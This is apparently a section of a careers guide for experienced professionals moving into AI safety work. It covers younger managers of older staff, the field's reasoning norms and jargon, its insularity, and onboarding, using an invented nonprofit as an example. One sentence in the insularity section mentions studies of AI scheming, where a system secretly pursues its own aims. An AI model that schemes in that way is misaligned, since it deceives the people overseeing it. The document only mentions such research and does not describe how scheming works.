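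There are few first-hand accounts of such pairings in AI safety, and none appears to give both sides. The complaints Patrick Gruban passed on came only from the more experienced people. The closest thing to a young manager's view comes from someone who took a leadership post in an EA organization in their late forties. They were grateful to work with smart young people, but saw the same risks they had faced running a start-up in their early twenties. The start-up failed, and they said they learned a lot from the failure.

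### Do younger managers cause harm?

Most research on older employees with younger managers measures age but not management experience, so it can't show whether a problem comes from a manager's youth or inexperience. The most worrying results come from *Younger supervisors, older subordinates* (Kunze and Menges, 2017), which compared 61 companies in Germany. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Mind the (‘age-inverse’) gap in the workplace* (2016), the researchers surveyed 7,802 employees, and 175 top managers rated their own firms against competitors. Employees reported anger, fear and disgust more often in companies with larger age gaps between younger supervisors and older subordinates, and companies where these emotions were more frequent had lower performance ratings.

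The Columbian, a newspaper, reported 12 percent more negative emotions in companies with more young managers of older staff. This figure measures emotions, not performance. It is also a rough guide, because Kunze and Menges focused on the size of the age gap, not the number of young managers. The results are correlations, and a struggling company might both promote young people quickly and make its staff miserable.

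Studies of individual managers and subordinates have mostly found little harm from age differences. *Does Age Matter to LMX and its Outcomes?*, by Truxillo and Burlacu, reviews research on relationships between leaders and the people they lead. In a study of 35 groundskeepers, Perry, Kulik and Zhou (1999) found that those who were older than their supervisors missed less work and did more to help beyond their formal duties. That sample is tiny, but larger studies in the review don't show much harm either. Among 272 pairs of supervisors and subordinates, age differences had no effect on how effective supervisors considered their subordinates, and only a marginal effect on how unclear subordinates found their roles.

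Findings on how older workers judge younger supervisors conflict, even between studies led by the same researcher. *The Older-Worker-Younger-Supervisor Dyad* (Collins, Hair and Rocco, 2009) found that older workers expected less of younger supervisors than younger workers did, and rated their leadership lower. This could matter because a supervisor whose staff expect little may lead less well. But Collins's 2006 dissertation, *Harnessing Pygmalion in reverse*, found no significant difference in leadership ratings. Its older workers were at least 50 and its younger supervisors at most 39, roughly the age gap in the invented group.

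Surveys by other researchers also had mixed results. Tay McNamara, a researcher at Boston College, described a study of more than 2,000 employees, 12 percent of whom had a supervisor at least ten years younger. People with younger supervisors generally found them less supportive than people with older supervisors did. But in another survey, from 2008, 90 percent of employees aged 50 or over who had younger supervisors said their supervisors helped them solve problems at work, compared with 86 percent of employees under 50.

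The newest study, *Too young to lead?* (Daldrop, Homan and Buengeler, 2025), compares stereotypes of leaders with stereotypes of age groups. It asked 201 people in the United States to describe a typical or an ideal leader, and another 711 to describe young, middle-aged or older adults using the same list of qualities. On a five-point scale, dedication ratings were about 1.28 points lower for young adults (aged 25 to 39) than for a typical leader, 0.63 points lower for middle-aged adults (40 to 54) and 0.81 points lower for older adults (55 to 69). Charisma ratings for young adults were closer to those for a typical leader than either older group's were.

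Older participants saw a larger mismatch, with a shortfall in dedication of about 1.8 points, compared with 1.0 among younger participants. Participants described age groups, not managers they had worked for, so these figures indicate a first impression that a young director may have to overcome.

Daldrop and colleagues also write that no evidence suggests young leaders are less effective than older ones, which is slightly too strong. Truxillo and Burlacu describe a six-year study of a large US corporation in which people with older leaders performed better, although the age difference between leader and subordinate had no effect. They suggest that older supervisors may have had better opportunities, such as sales, to give their subordinates.

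The evidence gives the charity director little reason to refuse a job because her manager would be 27, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is harmless. None of these studies covers a small nonprofit where the older person has just changed fields.

### Status, career timetables and hidden feelings

One explanation for the German results is that people have a rough idea of where they should be at a given age and compare themselves with others their age. Having a younger boss suggests to them that they have fallen behind. The Los Angeles Times' *Having a younger boss could hurt job performance* (2016), which covers the research, quotes Kunze and Menges as saying that older subordinates are "constantly reminded that they have failed to keep pace".

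This seems less true of someone who chose to change fields. The director didn't overtake the new head of operations, because they were never in the same career. Her old colleagues may not see it that way, though, and she may dread explaining the arrangement to them even if she is comfortable with a young manager herself. In the discussion under Bar's post, David Reinstein suggested that older people might worry about what their peers will think if they take direction from "a bunch of kids". He compared this to being a junior professor who has to sit at the graduate students' table at a conference. A title that makes sense outside the field may help a little. Real authority may help too, and it also seems to make people who feel overqualified less unhappy.

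People give young managers less status than older ones. Buengeler, Homan and Voelpel (2016), in *The challenge of being a young manager*, asked 113 students to imagine a team leader who was either 23 or 48. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the younger leader's status at 3.4 on average and the older leader's at 4.1. The students were about 19 themselves, so young people also associate age with status.

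Kunze and Menges found that the link between age gaps and poorer company performance disappeared where employees hid their feelings from their supervisors. Their explanation is that negative emotions spread to colleagues when people express them. But employers shouldn't ask people to hide their feelings. Fradera (2016), in *Young bosses supervising older workers fosters resentment, harms performance*, points out that suppressing emotions for a long time can lead to depression and poorer health, and Kunze and Menges themselves warn against a culture of suppression. In a group of 15, one person's resentment can quickly reach everyone, so it makes more sense to give that person somewhere else to take it, such as an adviser outside the organization.

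### When age matters less

A manager's youth seems to matter less when the manager is competent. KRIB's *UI study*, a report on research at the University of Iowa, quotes a researcher named Williams as saying that people accept and respect a younger boss who is doing a great job. When the boss is less competent, age begins to count against them. If that is right, young managers can reduce the age problem by learning to manage.

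Time may help too. Truxillo and Burlacu cite research on teams in which differences such as age mattered less as people learned about one another's personalities and abilities. This is a reason not to conclude too much from an awkward first month.

A sense of security may be another condition. In McNamara's analysis, people with a very low opinion of their own competence and worth found older supervisors more supportive than younger ones or those of their own age. McNamara thinks younger supervisors may be a problem mainly for this small minority, but also wonders whether events such as layoffs could make more people feel the same way. A career change could plausibly do so, since a person who has been good at her job for 17 years now has to ask what many of the words used in a meeting mean.

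The manager's own behavior may also matter. In the main study, Buengeler and colleagues followed 83 teams with 690 participating members at a German customer service and sales company. Team members rated how often their leader rewarded and recognized good work, and how often the leader consulted them. The company supplied records of who resigned or lost their job over the next two months.

The average leader was 32. Among leaders of about 27, more recognition was associated with fewer resignations (a standardized effect of −0.50), while more consultation was associated with more resignations (0.41, just short of statistical significance). For these younger leaders, a recognition score one standard deviation higher corresponded to a two-month resignation rate about 3.5 percentage points lower, and the same increase in consultation corresponded to a rate about 3 points higher. Among leaders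 of about 38, more consultation tended to be associated with fewer resignations.

Buengeler and colleagues think team members may take a young leader's questions as a sign of inexperience. They suggest encouraging young leaders to use recognition rather than consultation. This would be bad advice for a 27-year-old who manages an expert in an unfamiliar subject. The result is also fragile. Leaders who gave more recognition also consulted more (a correlation of 0.67), so the two effects are hard to separate, and the pattern weakened without three unusual teams. Overall, team members did not leave younger leaders more often. The analysis adjusted for the team's average age, so it is about young leaders in general rather than older people who report to them.

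A younger manager should make clear what he is asking of an older report. "What should we do about the budget?" can sound as if he wants her to rescue him. "I have to decide on Friday whether to hire two more people. Can you tell me by Wednesday what it would do to our cash?" shows that he needs her knowledge and will make the decision himself. He should also recognize her work, as long as the praise is specific. A 47-year-old may find "great job!" patronizing from someone twenty years younger, but she will probably like hearing that her new contract template saved a researcher two days.

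### Argument and authority

Even if both people behave well, they may have different ideas about what counts as a good reason. In an EA Forum discussion about older people in the movement, one commenter had seen many young people look for explicit arguments they could easily follow. The commenter admired this but thought they forgot about inferential distance, the gap in background knowledge between an expert making a claim and the listener. An expert's claim can be correct even if the listener doesn't know several of the steps that lead to it.

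Geoffrey Miller, then 57, replied that this goes wrong in two ways. Young people dismiss an older person's argument as incoherent because they can't follow it, even though it would be perfectly clear to that person's colleagues. Older people get exasperated when someone who knows much less ignores their decades of learning and won't do the work to catch up. They then fall back on "trust my authority", which sounds domineering and irrational to the young. Miller said he had made both mistakes many times, at different ages.

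Each mistake makes the other more likely. The director asks for an argument, and the head of operations gives a short one that assumes he knows how grants work. When he points out a gap, she takes it as disrespect and mentions her 17 years of experience. He has learned that claims based on status are usually weak, so he now trusts her less.

It isn't obvious who should give way. The commenter who had raised inferential distance was often happy to trust judgments that people couldn't fully explain over apparently solid arguments, but acknowledged that this could lead to mistakes as serious as those it avoided. The call center research on old habits suggests that an experienced person's instinct may fit her previous employer better than her new one.

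The director will often learn more by asking for cases than by asking for an argument. If he asks his experienced hire "When have you seen this go wrong?", she may describe a funder that paid four months late, and they can discuss whether the group's funders are similar. If he still can't judge, he can call another charity's finance director. He should also consider how serious a mistake would be. If she is uneasy about a new expenses app, he can try it anyway, but he should be much more cautious about a contract that commits the group to five years of rent.

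When a younger manager asks an experienced hire for her view, she can help by leaving her job history out of her first answer. If she says, "I'd wait, because two of our three grants end in June," he can check the reason.

### What to agree before she starts

The candidate and her future manager should discuss who decides what before she accepts the offer. Otherwise she may assume that being asked for advice gives her a veto, while he assumes he can ignore the advice. A single page would be enough to record this for the invented group.

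| Decision | Who decides | Whose advice comes first | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll, accounting and recruitment systems | Head of operations | Staff who will use them | She decides, and they review the result after three months |
| Spending up to $10,000 within the budget | Head of operations | Nobody's | The director can raise it later but can't reverse it |
| New research posts | Director | Head of operations, in writing, on cost | He decides and records her objection |
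| The junior colleague's goals and workload | Head of operations | The junior colleague | She decides |
| Minimum cash reserve | Board | Both of them | The board decides |
| A possible breach of the law or a grant agreement | Board | A lawyer | Either of them can call the chair the same day |

The page won't cover everything, so they also need to routinely write down important decisions and the reasons for them. One person in Linnik and Ismaili's first study worked at a six-year-old organization that had no record of how it had reached its decisions, and had to piece the history together through chains of former staff. An experienced newcomer who can't find out why a rule exists is likely to assume there is no good reason for it.

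While they are still on good terms, the experienced hire and her director should agree on how she can escalate a disagreement. She might first ask him for a second conversation, then bring in the other director, and go to the board chair only about matters that could seriously harm the organization. She should tell her director before each step, unless she suspects him of misconduct. If the board is mostly the founders' friends, the organization should also name an outside adviser.

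The director also has to judge her work, including parts he doesn't understand. *Supervisor subordinate age dissimilarity and its impact on supervisory ratings* (Scholarios and Van der Heijden, 2021) discusses the danger that supervisors give older subordinates less credit than they deserve. Clear goals make it harder to underrate her work. They might be that everyone is paid correctly and on time, that the directors get monthly accounts by the tenth, and that the group fills ten posts within a year at an agreed cost. An outside accountant can check the quality of the accounts once a year. People who come from business may be used to revenue targets, and one of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees found nothing equivalent in their new organization, so it is worth drafting the goals together.

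Somebody should also coach the manager. Buengeler and colleagues recommend mentoring and coaching for young leaders, especially early in their careers. A manager at another nonprofit who meets him for an hour every two weeks would be a better choice than the head of operations. She has managed far more people than he has and could teach him to read a cash-flow forecast, but he manages her and sets her pay, so she would have a conflict of interest in advising him on how to manage people.

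Before accepting, a candidate can learn a lot about a young manager by asking him when someone who reports to him last changed his mind, where he goes for advice about managing, and which decisions he would find hardest to give up. She should also ask to talk to one of the researchers he supervises. The director can ask her how she has dealt with a manager who knew less than she did about her work. Most people with long careers have had such a manager, often someone older than themselves.

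### A dispute about reserves

Suppose that in January the group spends $200,000 a month and has $1.2 million in reserve. Its main grant covers current spending until the end of June, and the funder hasn't yet decided whether to renew it. The director wants four more researchers to start on February 1. Each would cost $15,000 a month, which would have to come out of the reserve. By the end of June, the group would have $900,000 left, enough for about three and a half months at the new rate of spending. The head of operations wants to keep enough in reserve for six months.

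When this goes badly, he announces the plan at a staff meeting, and she tells him in front of everyone that no responsible organization would do it. He asks why six months and not five. She replies that anyone who has worked in finance knows why. He says that AI is moving too fast for the group to sit on its money, which she hears as an accusation that she doesn't understand the mission. He hires all four researchers. She stops objecting in meetings and starts telling the junior colleague that the director is reckless.

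In June, the funder postpones its decision until the end of September. By then the group would have $120,000 left, enough for about two weeks. She was right about the risk, but neither is likely to trust the other more as a result. If the grant had arrived on time, he would have concluded that she worries too much, and the decision to take that risk would have been just as poor.

When it goes well, he tells her about the idea before anyone else and asks what it would do to the reserve. She asks what the reserve is for rather than starting with six months, and they agree that it should let the group close in an orderly way if the funder refuses. That would take four months, one to look for other money and three for staff notice. She then sends him a table that assumes full spending throughout.

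| New researchers in February | Reserve at the end of June | Cost of four months | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Two | $1,050,000 | $920,000 | $130,000 |
| Three | $975,000 | $980,000 | −$5,000 |
| Four | $900,000 | $1,040,000 | −$140,000 |

Unlike her, he knows that the funder has renewed the group's last three grants, two on time and one two months late, so he thinks a delay is more likely than a refusal. She realizes that six months was the rule at her old charity, where hospitals often paid very late. He sees that with four new researchers the group might not be able to pay people for their notice period.

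They propose a four-month minimum to the board, which accepts it. He hires two researchers and tells the other two candidates he will make them offers if the grant comes through. She would still have preferred to hire only one, and he records her preference and her reason. She then supports the decision in front of the staff.

They still disagree slightly at the end, but the decision was his to make, and her advice changed it. His knowledge of the funder also changed her view of how large the reserve should be. In the first version, neither learned what the other knew.

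### Early signs of trouble

Small changes in behavior usually appear before an open conflict. Each of the signs below is worth a conversation within a week or two, though none proves that the arrangement is failing.

| Sign | What may be behind it | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| She hears about a new post after he has offered it to someone | The directors still make decisions in a private chat | Delay any offer until she has commented on the cost |
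| He reopens decisions that belong to her | He thinks she lacks context, or finds it hard to let go | He tells her what she is missing and leaves the decision with her |
| Staff keep bringing him questions about pay and contracts | He keeps answering them | He sends every such question to her |
| He cancels their weekly meetings | He thinks he has nothing to offer someone so experienced | Use the time for decisions she needs from him and obstacles he can remove |
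| She no longer disagrees with anything | She has decided that it is pointless | Ask for her strongest objection to the next big plan, and answer it |
| Both complain to the same colleague | They have nowhere else to go | Bring in the outside adviser, first separately and then together |

Her silence is the easiest of these to miss, because a busy manager may mistake it for agreement. It deserves more attention than an argument, since he can respond to an objection he has heard.

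If the same problem returns after two honest conversations, the group should consider changing the reporting line. The other director might be a better manager for her, or the directors might divide their work so that one handles all staff matters and is trained for it. She should keep her title, pay and authority, and the directors should tell the staff that the reporting arrangement was at fault. Waiting for her and her manager to get used to each other makes sense if the trouble is awkwardness about age, but it is unlikely to help if he keeps taking back her decisions.

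## Learning the field's norms and vocabulary

In the better version of the dispute over reserves, the head of operations gave figures and reasons that her director could check. Many AI safety teams expect everyone to do this. Linnik and Ismaili concluded from their interviews with employers that a person can care deeply about AI risk and still find such a team difficult to work in, because its members insist on explicit reasoning, think constantly about cost-effectiveness and ignore many workplace conventions.

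### What the norms are for

Reasoning transparency lets colleagues check a conclusion without having to trust the person who reached it. This is useful in a field where many people have short track records and nobody can yet test the most important predictions.

People in these teams also attach probabilities to ordinary statements. "The grant will probably come through" could mean 55 percent to one person and 90 percent to another, and they would plan differently. Giving numbers makes the difference visible and lets people check someone's judgment over time, since a well-calibrated person who claims to be 70 percent sure is right about 70 percent of the time. 80,000 Hours describes many of the employers it works with as "borderline maniacal" about honesty and calibration. "I'd say 60 percent" is usually a rough guess that the speaker expects to revise, though it can sound absurdly precise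 to a newcomer.

Rank should count for little in an argument. In one interview question from the 80,000 Hours article, the interviewer asks candidates for a belief that most of their friends don't share, and warns them to expect an argument whatever they say, to see how they respond to a challenge. In a hospital or a ministry, contradicting a superior in front of others can damage a career, so an experienced hire from either may take a junior researcher's objection as an insult, or keep her own objections to herself. She is right to be a little careful, because the director still sets her pay.

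Another interview question is whether the candidate did more good in their last job than an average employee would have. A good answer might begin with a project that made no difference, although most interview coaching would prepare candidates to list achievements. The employer wants colleagues who report their mistakes early. Someone from health care may already know this norm from case reviews, in which clinicians discuss what went wrong in a patient's care.

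Cost-effectiveness reasoning comes from EA and means comparing each use of money or time with the best alternative. If the invented research group considers a $30,000 staff retreat, somebody will point out that the same money would fund a researcher for two months. Such comparisons are routine and don't imply that the person who proposed the retreat is wasteful. The weakness of this reasoning is that a retreat's costs are much easier to count than its benefits, such as preventing a resignation.

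The overlap between work and social life has less of a purpose, and developed because the field was small and concentrated in a few cities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some researchers live with, date and spend time online with only each other, especially in EA and rationalist circles. (Rationalists are a community devoted to better reasoning, centered on the forum LessWrong, which hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk.) Close friends share information quickly, but a 47-year-old with children won't be there when two colleagues settle next year's priorities over dinner at a shared house. A colleague's partner may also work for a funder. Transformer's interviewees thought people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith, although the appearance of a conflict remains.

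### Words that come up in meetings

| Term | Meaning | How it might come up |
|---|---|---|
| Crux | A point that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it | "My crux is whether the funder pays on time." |
| Updating | Becoming more or less confident because of new evidence | "Two failed hiring rounds have updated me toward using a recruiter." |
| Inside view | A prediction based on the details of the case | "We have a strong shortlist, so this will take six weeks." |
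| Outside view | A prediction based on how similar cases turned out | "Our last four hires each took three months." |
| Timelines | Someone's estimate of when AI will reach a certain level of ability | "With my timelines, a ten-year plan is pointless." |
| Takeoff | The speed at which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it | "In a fast takeoff, nobody would have time to pass a law." |
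| Theory of change | The steps by which a group expects its work to reduce risk | "Who would read this paper, and what would they do differently?" |
| Counterfactual impact | The difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway | "Would she have found a job without our program?" |
| Expected value | The average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is | "A 10 percent chance of $500,000 is worth $50,000, before the cost of applying." |
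| Bottleneck | The shortage that holds everything else up | "We have enough money. Managers are the bottleneck." |
| P(doom) | Someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster | Mostly at lunch |

Many experienced hires will already know some of the field's concepts, sometimes under another name. An insurer works with expected values, and a charity's operations director has probably helped write a theory of change for a funder.

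Familiar words with a second meaning can cause more trouble. "Short timelines" refers to the expectation that advanced AI will arrive soon, not to project deadlines. "Alignment" can refer to an AI system that does what people intend, or to a job candidate who shares the mission. Even "AI safety" is ambiguous. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes how, in May 2026, a former Google employee invited laid-off tech workers to talk about careers in the field and received 27 calls within a day. Callers who had worked in trust and safety, the part of a tech company that deals with abuse and harmful content, tended to assume that AI safety was the same kind of work. One gave the example of an AI-generated image whose satanic symbols might draw people into a cult. Someone with this background could agree with an interviewer about the importance of safety while thinking of a different problem.

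### What must a newcomer know?

gergo offers the longest answer. His list has more than 20 concepts (including existential risk twice, once as "x-risk"), nine books or collections of essays, and 14 people, four of whom he describes as the field's top opponents. He also recommends knowing about the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor, and about why some AI safety organizations now keep their distance from EA.

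He doesn't expect people to accept all these ideas, and thinks many of them will matter less as the field grows. He illustrates why context matters with the story of a skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected after the first round and had no idea why. After attending an EA conference, they told him, "Oh, I get it now." The story suggests that they had lacked something the employer looked for, but it can't show that they would have done the job badly without it.

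Chris Leong thought the list was too long. He doubted that any job seeker needed to look up Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who champions faster AI development, and gergo removed the name, though it is still in his Substack version. The former Google employee had a similar problem with a guide to AI safety resources, which contained far too much for people new to the field.

David Kristoffersson, the hiring manager who cared about ideas more than jargon, gave a further reason for separating the two. He thinks people enjoy using a group's special terms, even when a standard term exists, because it shows that they belong, and that this shuts others out. He had concluded that EA and AI safety groups hired too many insiders, and set out to hire more widely without losing the focus on the mission. He expects applicants to know some ideas already, such as existential risk, but thinks they can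 pick up others. For example, an applicant who has never heard of "moral patienthood" will soon understand the question of whether a being's interests matter morally.

Kristoffersson's standard is better for hiring. A candidate can learn the word "crux" in a minute, so an interviewer learns more by asking "What would change your mind about this?", which tests whether the candidate can find one. But gergo's list may more accurately describe what some employers look for. Some of the reading is also normal preparation. Denis, a senior professional who has hired for both companies and mission-driven organizations, wrote that he would find it odd in any field if applicants claimed to be passionate about a subject they hadn't read about.

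Reading has limits, though, because organizations often don't publish their theories of change, or even write them down internally, as gergo admits. Peter Drotos, a hardware specialist trying to enter the field, found that his lack of context hurt him most when he tried to gain it, because career advisers and conferences expected applicants to have it already. Aleksei Khvostov, writing on the EA Forum, pointed out that people from non-English-speaking backgrounds also have to learn British and American career norms and a particular style of reasoning in public. Even a native speaker who has spent twenty years in a ministry may be confused when asked to "push back" on a director's draft.

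### Politics and religion

Some newcomers suspect that they also have to share their colleagues' politics. Geoffrey Miller complained that candidates had to signal left-leaning, atheist and globalist values, which he called the water in which younger generations swim. He meant that people don't notice an expectation if nearly everyone around them already meets it. Patrick Gruban agreed that the EA community leans left overall, but didn't think being in the minority had made him unwelcome.

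Miller and Gruban can both be right, since most of a team can share the same views without the team requiring them of anyone. A religious conservative on such a team may hear jokes at lunch that assume everyone present is secular and votes the same way. She may reasonably wonder what would happen if she spoke up, even though nobody intends the jokes as a test. Miller and Gruban were describing their own experience, and neither cited figures, so their exchange can't show whether candidates lose jobs over their views.

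Employers can at least leave politics out of their definition of value alignment. A churchgoer can share all the beliefs about impact and AI risk that Kristoffersson looks for. A policy group also has a practical reason to hire people with different politics, because it will need to persuade legislators from more than one party.

### Weeks, months or years

Several employers told Linnik and Ismaili that for most generalist jobs a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while a senior person's judgment and outside contacts take years to develop. One organization hired someone with no AI safety experience to handle its relations with other institutions. That person had enough context within weeks and greatly improved the organization's efficiency.

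In 2026, *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggested that perhaps a week of reading and a weekend workshop could bring mid-career professionals up to a reasonable level. The proposal is modeled partly on Praxis, an event whose organizers used competition results to pick champion debaters, sent them reading and gave them two days of talks and discussions about AI safety.

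Leong was skeptical of both claims. He doubted that people could learn enough in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring, which he didn't think anyone provided, and he suspected that those who said otherwise had low standards. His main reason was that people in the field see the world in very different ways. A newcomer can reduce each view to a few bullet points and think they understand it, a mistake Leong said he had made himself. He cited the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a language is tied to a way of life. Leong thought people could learn a shallow version of another outlook alone, but that most needed structured help to reason from within it.

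According to the workshop proposal, participants should leave wanting to join the field, and the organizers should skip the field's internal debates, which motivated people can study later. Even if the workshop worked perfectly, participants would still lack most of what Leong has in mind. Leong accepted that someone in operations might need only the basics at first and could learn the rest over time.

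Grantmaking is at the other extreme. Tom Rowlands, writing in a personal capacity while working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said a background in finance or venture capital could provide great skills for the job. But a grantmaker might also need to judge which theories of change are convincing and know roughly who else is funding what. Spending two hours on each of the 115 entries in McAleese's list of organizations would take 230 hours, almost six working weeks, and a new grantmaker would still know little about which of them do good work.

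A commenter under Marais's post explained why communications falls somewhere in between. Someone doing communications for a research group has to understand roughly what the group is working on to explain it to others. An ideal grantmaker could also predict whether the research is likely to succeed.

Nobody has measured the times below. They are rough estimates for someone who already has the professional skills, spends a few hours a week learning and has a colleague to ask.

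| Role | What the person needs to be able to do | Time to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Follow a staff meeting and know what the main grants allow | One or two weeks |
| Head of operations | Cost a research plan and notice when its assumptions look odd | One or two months |
| Communications lead | Explain the research accurately and answer common objections | Two or three months |
| Research manager | Tell whether a project is stuck or merely slow | Disputed, perhaps a few months with a technical background and much longer without one |
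| Grantmaker or head of strategy | Compare approaches that experts disagree about | A year or more |

*Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* similarly ranks value alignment as most critical in research, followed by policy, program management, and finally operations and systems. The ranking is tentative, and the post leaves open whether a highly skilled person who cares about AI generally must also be convinced of the catastrophic risks.

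People therefore disagree about speed partly because they have different jobs in mind. Employers who say "weeks" are usually thinking of generalists and may remember the hires who learned fastest. Leong and Rowlands are thinking of people who will influence strategy. But a head of operations can move from the second row of the table to the last without anyone deciding it, just because she attends every leadership meeting. If the invented group wants her opinion on which research team to expand, it should give her time to learn and someone to argue with.

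BlueDot tried more intensive teaching with *Context Week*, which brought 24 people to Berkeley for four days from August 31, 2026. Some were exploring AI safety and others already worked in it. They read primary sources, compared strategies for responding to advanced AI and debated sides the organizers assigned them. Defending a view you don't hold is fairly close to the structured help Leong described. He had taught on BlueDot's online courses and expected this format to do more for cultural fit, but one group this small can't establish how much people can learn in four days.

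### Costs of insularity

Shared concepts save time. Two people who both know what a crux is can find the point they disagree about in five minutes instead of an hour. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer after vetting applicants for his new team that it is also easier to work with people you know. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

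But people who only talk to each other can miss what others already know. Transformer reports that natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in those venues. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Hiring managers make a similar assumption when they think they already know all the eligible candidates.

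Insularity can also distort conclusions. One group of researchers warned that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the errors of ape-language research from 50 years ago. Most of the people who run the scheming studies belong to a close community that already expects dangerous AI soon, so they may be too quick to interpret results as scheming. That is a good reason to have the studies checked by people who would be surprised to find scheming, though it doesn't show that the studies are wrong.

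Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of the organizations the article describes, so the article is partly a criticism from within. It relies on interviews and examples, which can't show how much insularity harms the field's research.

The benefit of shared concepts may also be smaller than insiders think. One EA Forum commenter guessed that about half of what looks like a common way of thinking in EA is a common way of speaking. *New talent is coming to AI safety* leaves open which of the field's practices depend on its special context and which are ordinary practices under another name. A team can test a term by replacing it with plain words. "What's your theory of change?" can be replaced by "How will this help?" without losing anything, so there is no reason to make a newcomer learn the phrase first. "Outside view" is harder to replace because it reminds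 people to look up how similar cases turned out, which they tend to forget otherwise.

### Rewriting a recommendation

Suppose the invented group has to leave its office, and the new head of operations has found a replacement with room for 25 people. At her old charity, she might have written this to the chief executive:

> I reviewed the options thoroughly and recommend the three-year lease on the Mill Street office, with a break clause. It is excellent value, supports our growth and follows best practice in the sector. I am confident this is the right choice. Could you confirm by Friday?

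A busy chief executive who has trusted her for seven years would probably be happy with this. The 27-year-old director has no way to tell whether "thorough" means two days of work or two phone calls. A version for him could look like this:

> I recommend the three-year lease on the Mill Street office with a clause that lets us leave after one year. I'm about 85 percent confident that it's the best of the three options in the table. The choice depends mainly on how likely we are to leave after a year. I'd say 25 percent, because two of the eight small nonprofits I called had left that early. If you think it's below about 13 percent, we should take the cheaper lease without the clause. Being able to sublet would also favor the cheaper lease, but I haven't checked whether we could. The landlord was vague about who pays for heating repairs. I can't quantify that risk, but vague answers have cost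 me money before, so I want the answer in writing. I need a decision by Friday, because someone else wants the office.

| Option | Cost if the group stays three years | Cost if it leaves after one year | Expected cost with a 25 percent chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease with break clause, $13,000 a month | $468,000 | $182,000, including a penalty of two months' rent | $396,500 |
| Lease without break clause, $12,000 a month | $432,000 | $432,000 | $432,000 |
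| 25 coworking desks, $17,500 a month | $630,000 | $210,000 | $525,000 |

The 13 percent comes from comparing the two leases. The clause costs an extra $36,000 if the group stays and saves $250,000 if it leaves, so the clause saves money on average when the chance of leaving is above 36 ÷ (36 + 250), or about 12.6 percent.

The director can now question the 25 percent estimate without questioning her competence. He may know, for example, that the group is discussing a merger, which would make an early move more likely. He can also see what she hasn't checked. Her remark about the landlord is the kind of experienced instinct that the first version left out, and she doesn't present it as a calculation. She uses an outside view and a crux without naming either, so a board member from another field could follow the argument too.

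The second version took much longer to prepare. Eight phone calls and a table are reasonable for a commitment of more than $400,000 but would be excessive for buying a printer. The numbers are also less certain than they look, because two out of eight is a tiny sample and the 85 percent is only her own judgment. Being this candid outside the group could do harm, since a landlord who reads that the tenant has a 25 percent chance of leaving may prefer the other applicant.

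The table also doesn't show the best argument for the clause. The clause saves only $35,500 on average, but the group is most likely to leave early if it loses its main grant, which is when it could least afford two more years of rent. An experienced finance director would probably have thought of that before making any calls, and should put it in the first paragraph.

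## The first three months in the job

The new head of operations could find out how often small nonprofits leave their offices early, but she couldn't know that her own group was discussing a merger unless somebody told her. Onboarding means telling newcomers such things and helping them settle in. Experienced hires can easily get too little of it. Leaders often hire a senior person because they are short of time, so they may hand over the work on the first morning and go back to their own. A 47-year-old who has run a department may be embarrassed to ask how expenses work, and her 27-year-old director may feel presumptuous explaining it. In the invented group, welcoming new staff would normally be the new head of operations' own job.

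Nobody appears to have measured how much onboarding AI safety organizations provide. Research on other organizations gives little support to the idea that senior hires need less of it. In *Jump-Starting the Socialization Experience*, Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2020) were surprised to find that newcomers in higher-level jobs did not adjust better at first. Newcomers who had a workstation ready on the first day adjusted better, and those who met their manager that day tended to feel more accepted early on. A young organization can do both by ordering a laptop in time and keeping the director's morning free.

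### Decisions nobody wrote down

A new head of operations knows how payroll works, but she doesn't know which researcher never reads email, why the group pays everyone at the same level the same salary, or that the directors settle most questions on a walk every Thursday. She can learn about the email by making a mistake or two. The reasons for past decisions, such as the salary policy, are harder to discover because the people who made those decisions may have left.

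This was the problem at the six-year-old organization that had no record of its decisions. Offboarding, the routine for collecting what people know before they leave, was another gap that came up in Linnik and Ismaili's interviews. Only one interviewee mentioned missing systems directly, but several others described consequences that suggested the same problem. Linnik and Ismaili worry that adding people to an organization without such systems achieves little that lasts, because the organization starts again from nothing each time someone leaves.

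The two directors could write a short history of decisions before the newcomer arrives. Ten entries would probably cover most of what would otherwise confuse her, and they could write them in an afternoon. One might look like this:

> March 2025: We pay all researchers at the same level the same salary. Two people had nearly resigned over a difference of $6,000. We knew we would lose some candidates because of this. We'll reconsider if we lose three good ones over pay in a year. Maya has left but is happy to talk about it.

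She can learn from the entry when she can reopen the question without seeming to attack anyone, and who to call.

Unwritten rules are harder to list because people who have followed them for years no longer notice them. The last person to join will remember them better than the founders do. The directors could ask that person what surprised them in their first month and pass the answers on to the new hire.

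### What helps newcomers adjust

Researchers usually judge how well newcomers are settling in by whether they understand what the job requires (role clarity), feel able to do it (task mastery) and feel accepted by colleagues. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (Bauer, Bodner and colleagues, 2007) combined 70 studies that used these measures. Newcomers who sought more information scored slightly higher on all three, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.17. Structured onboarding was also associated with better adjustment.

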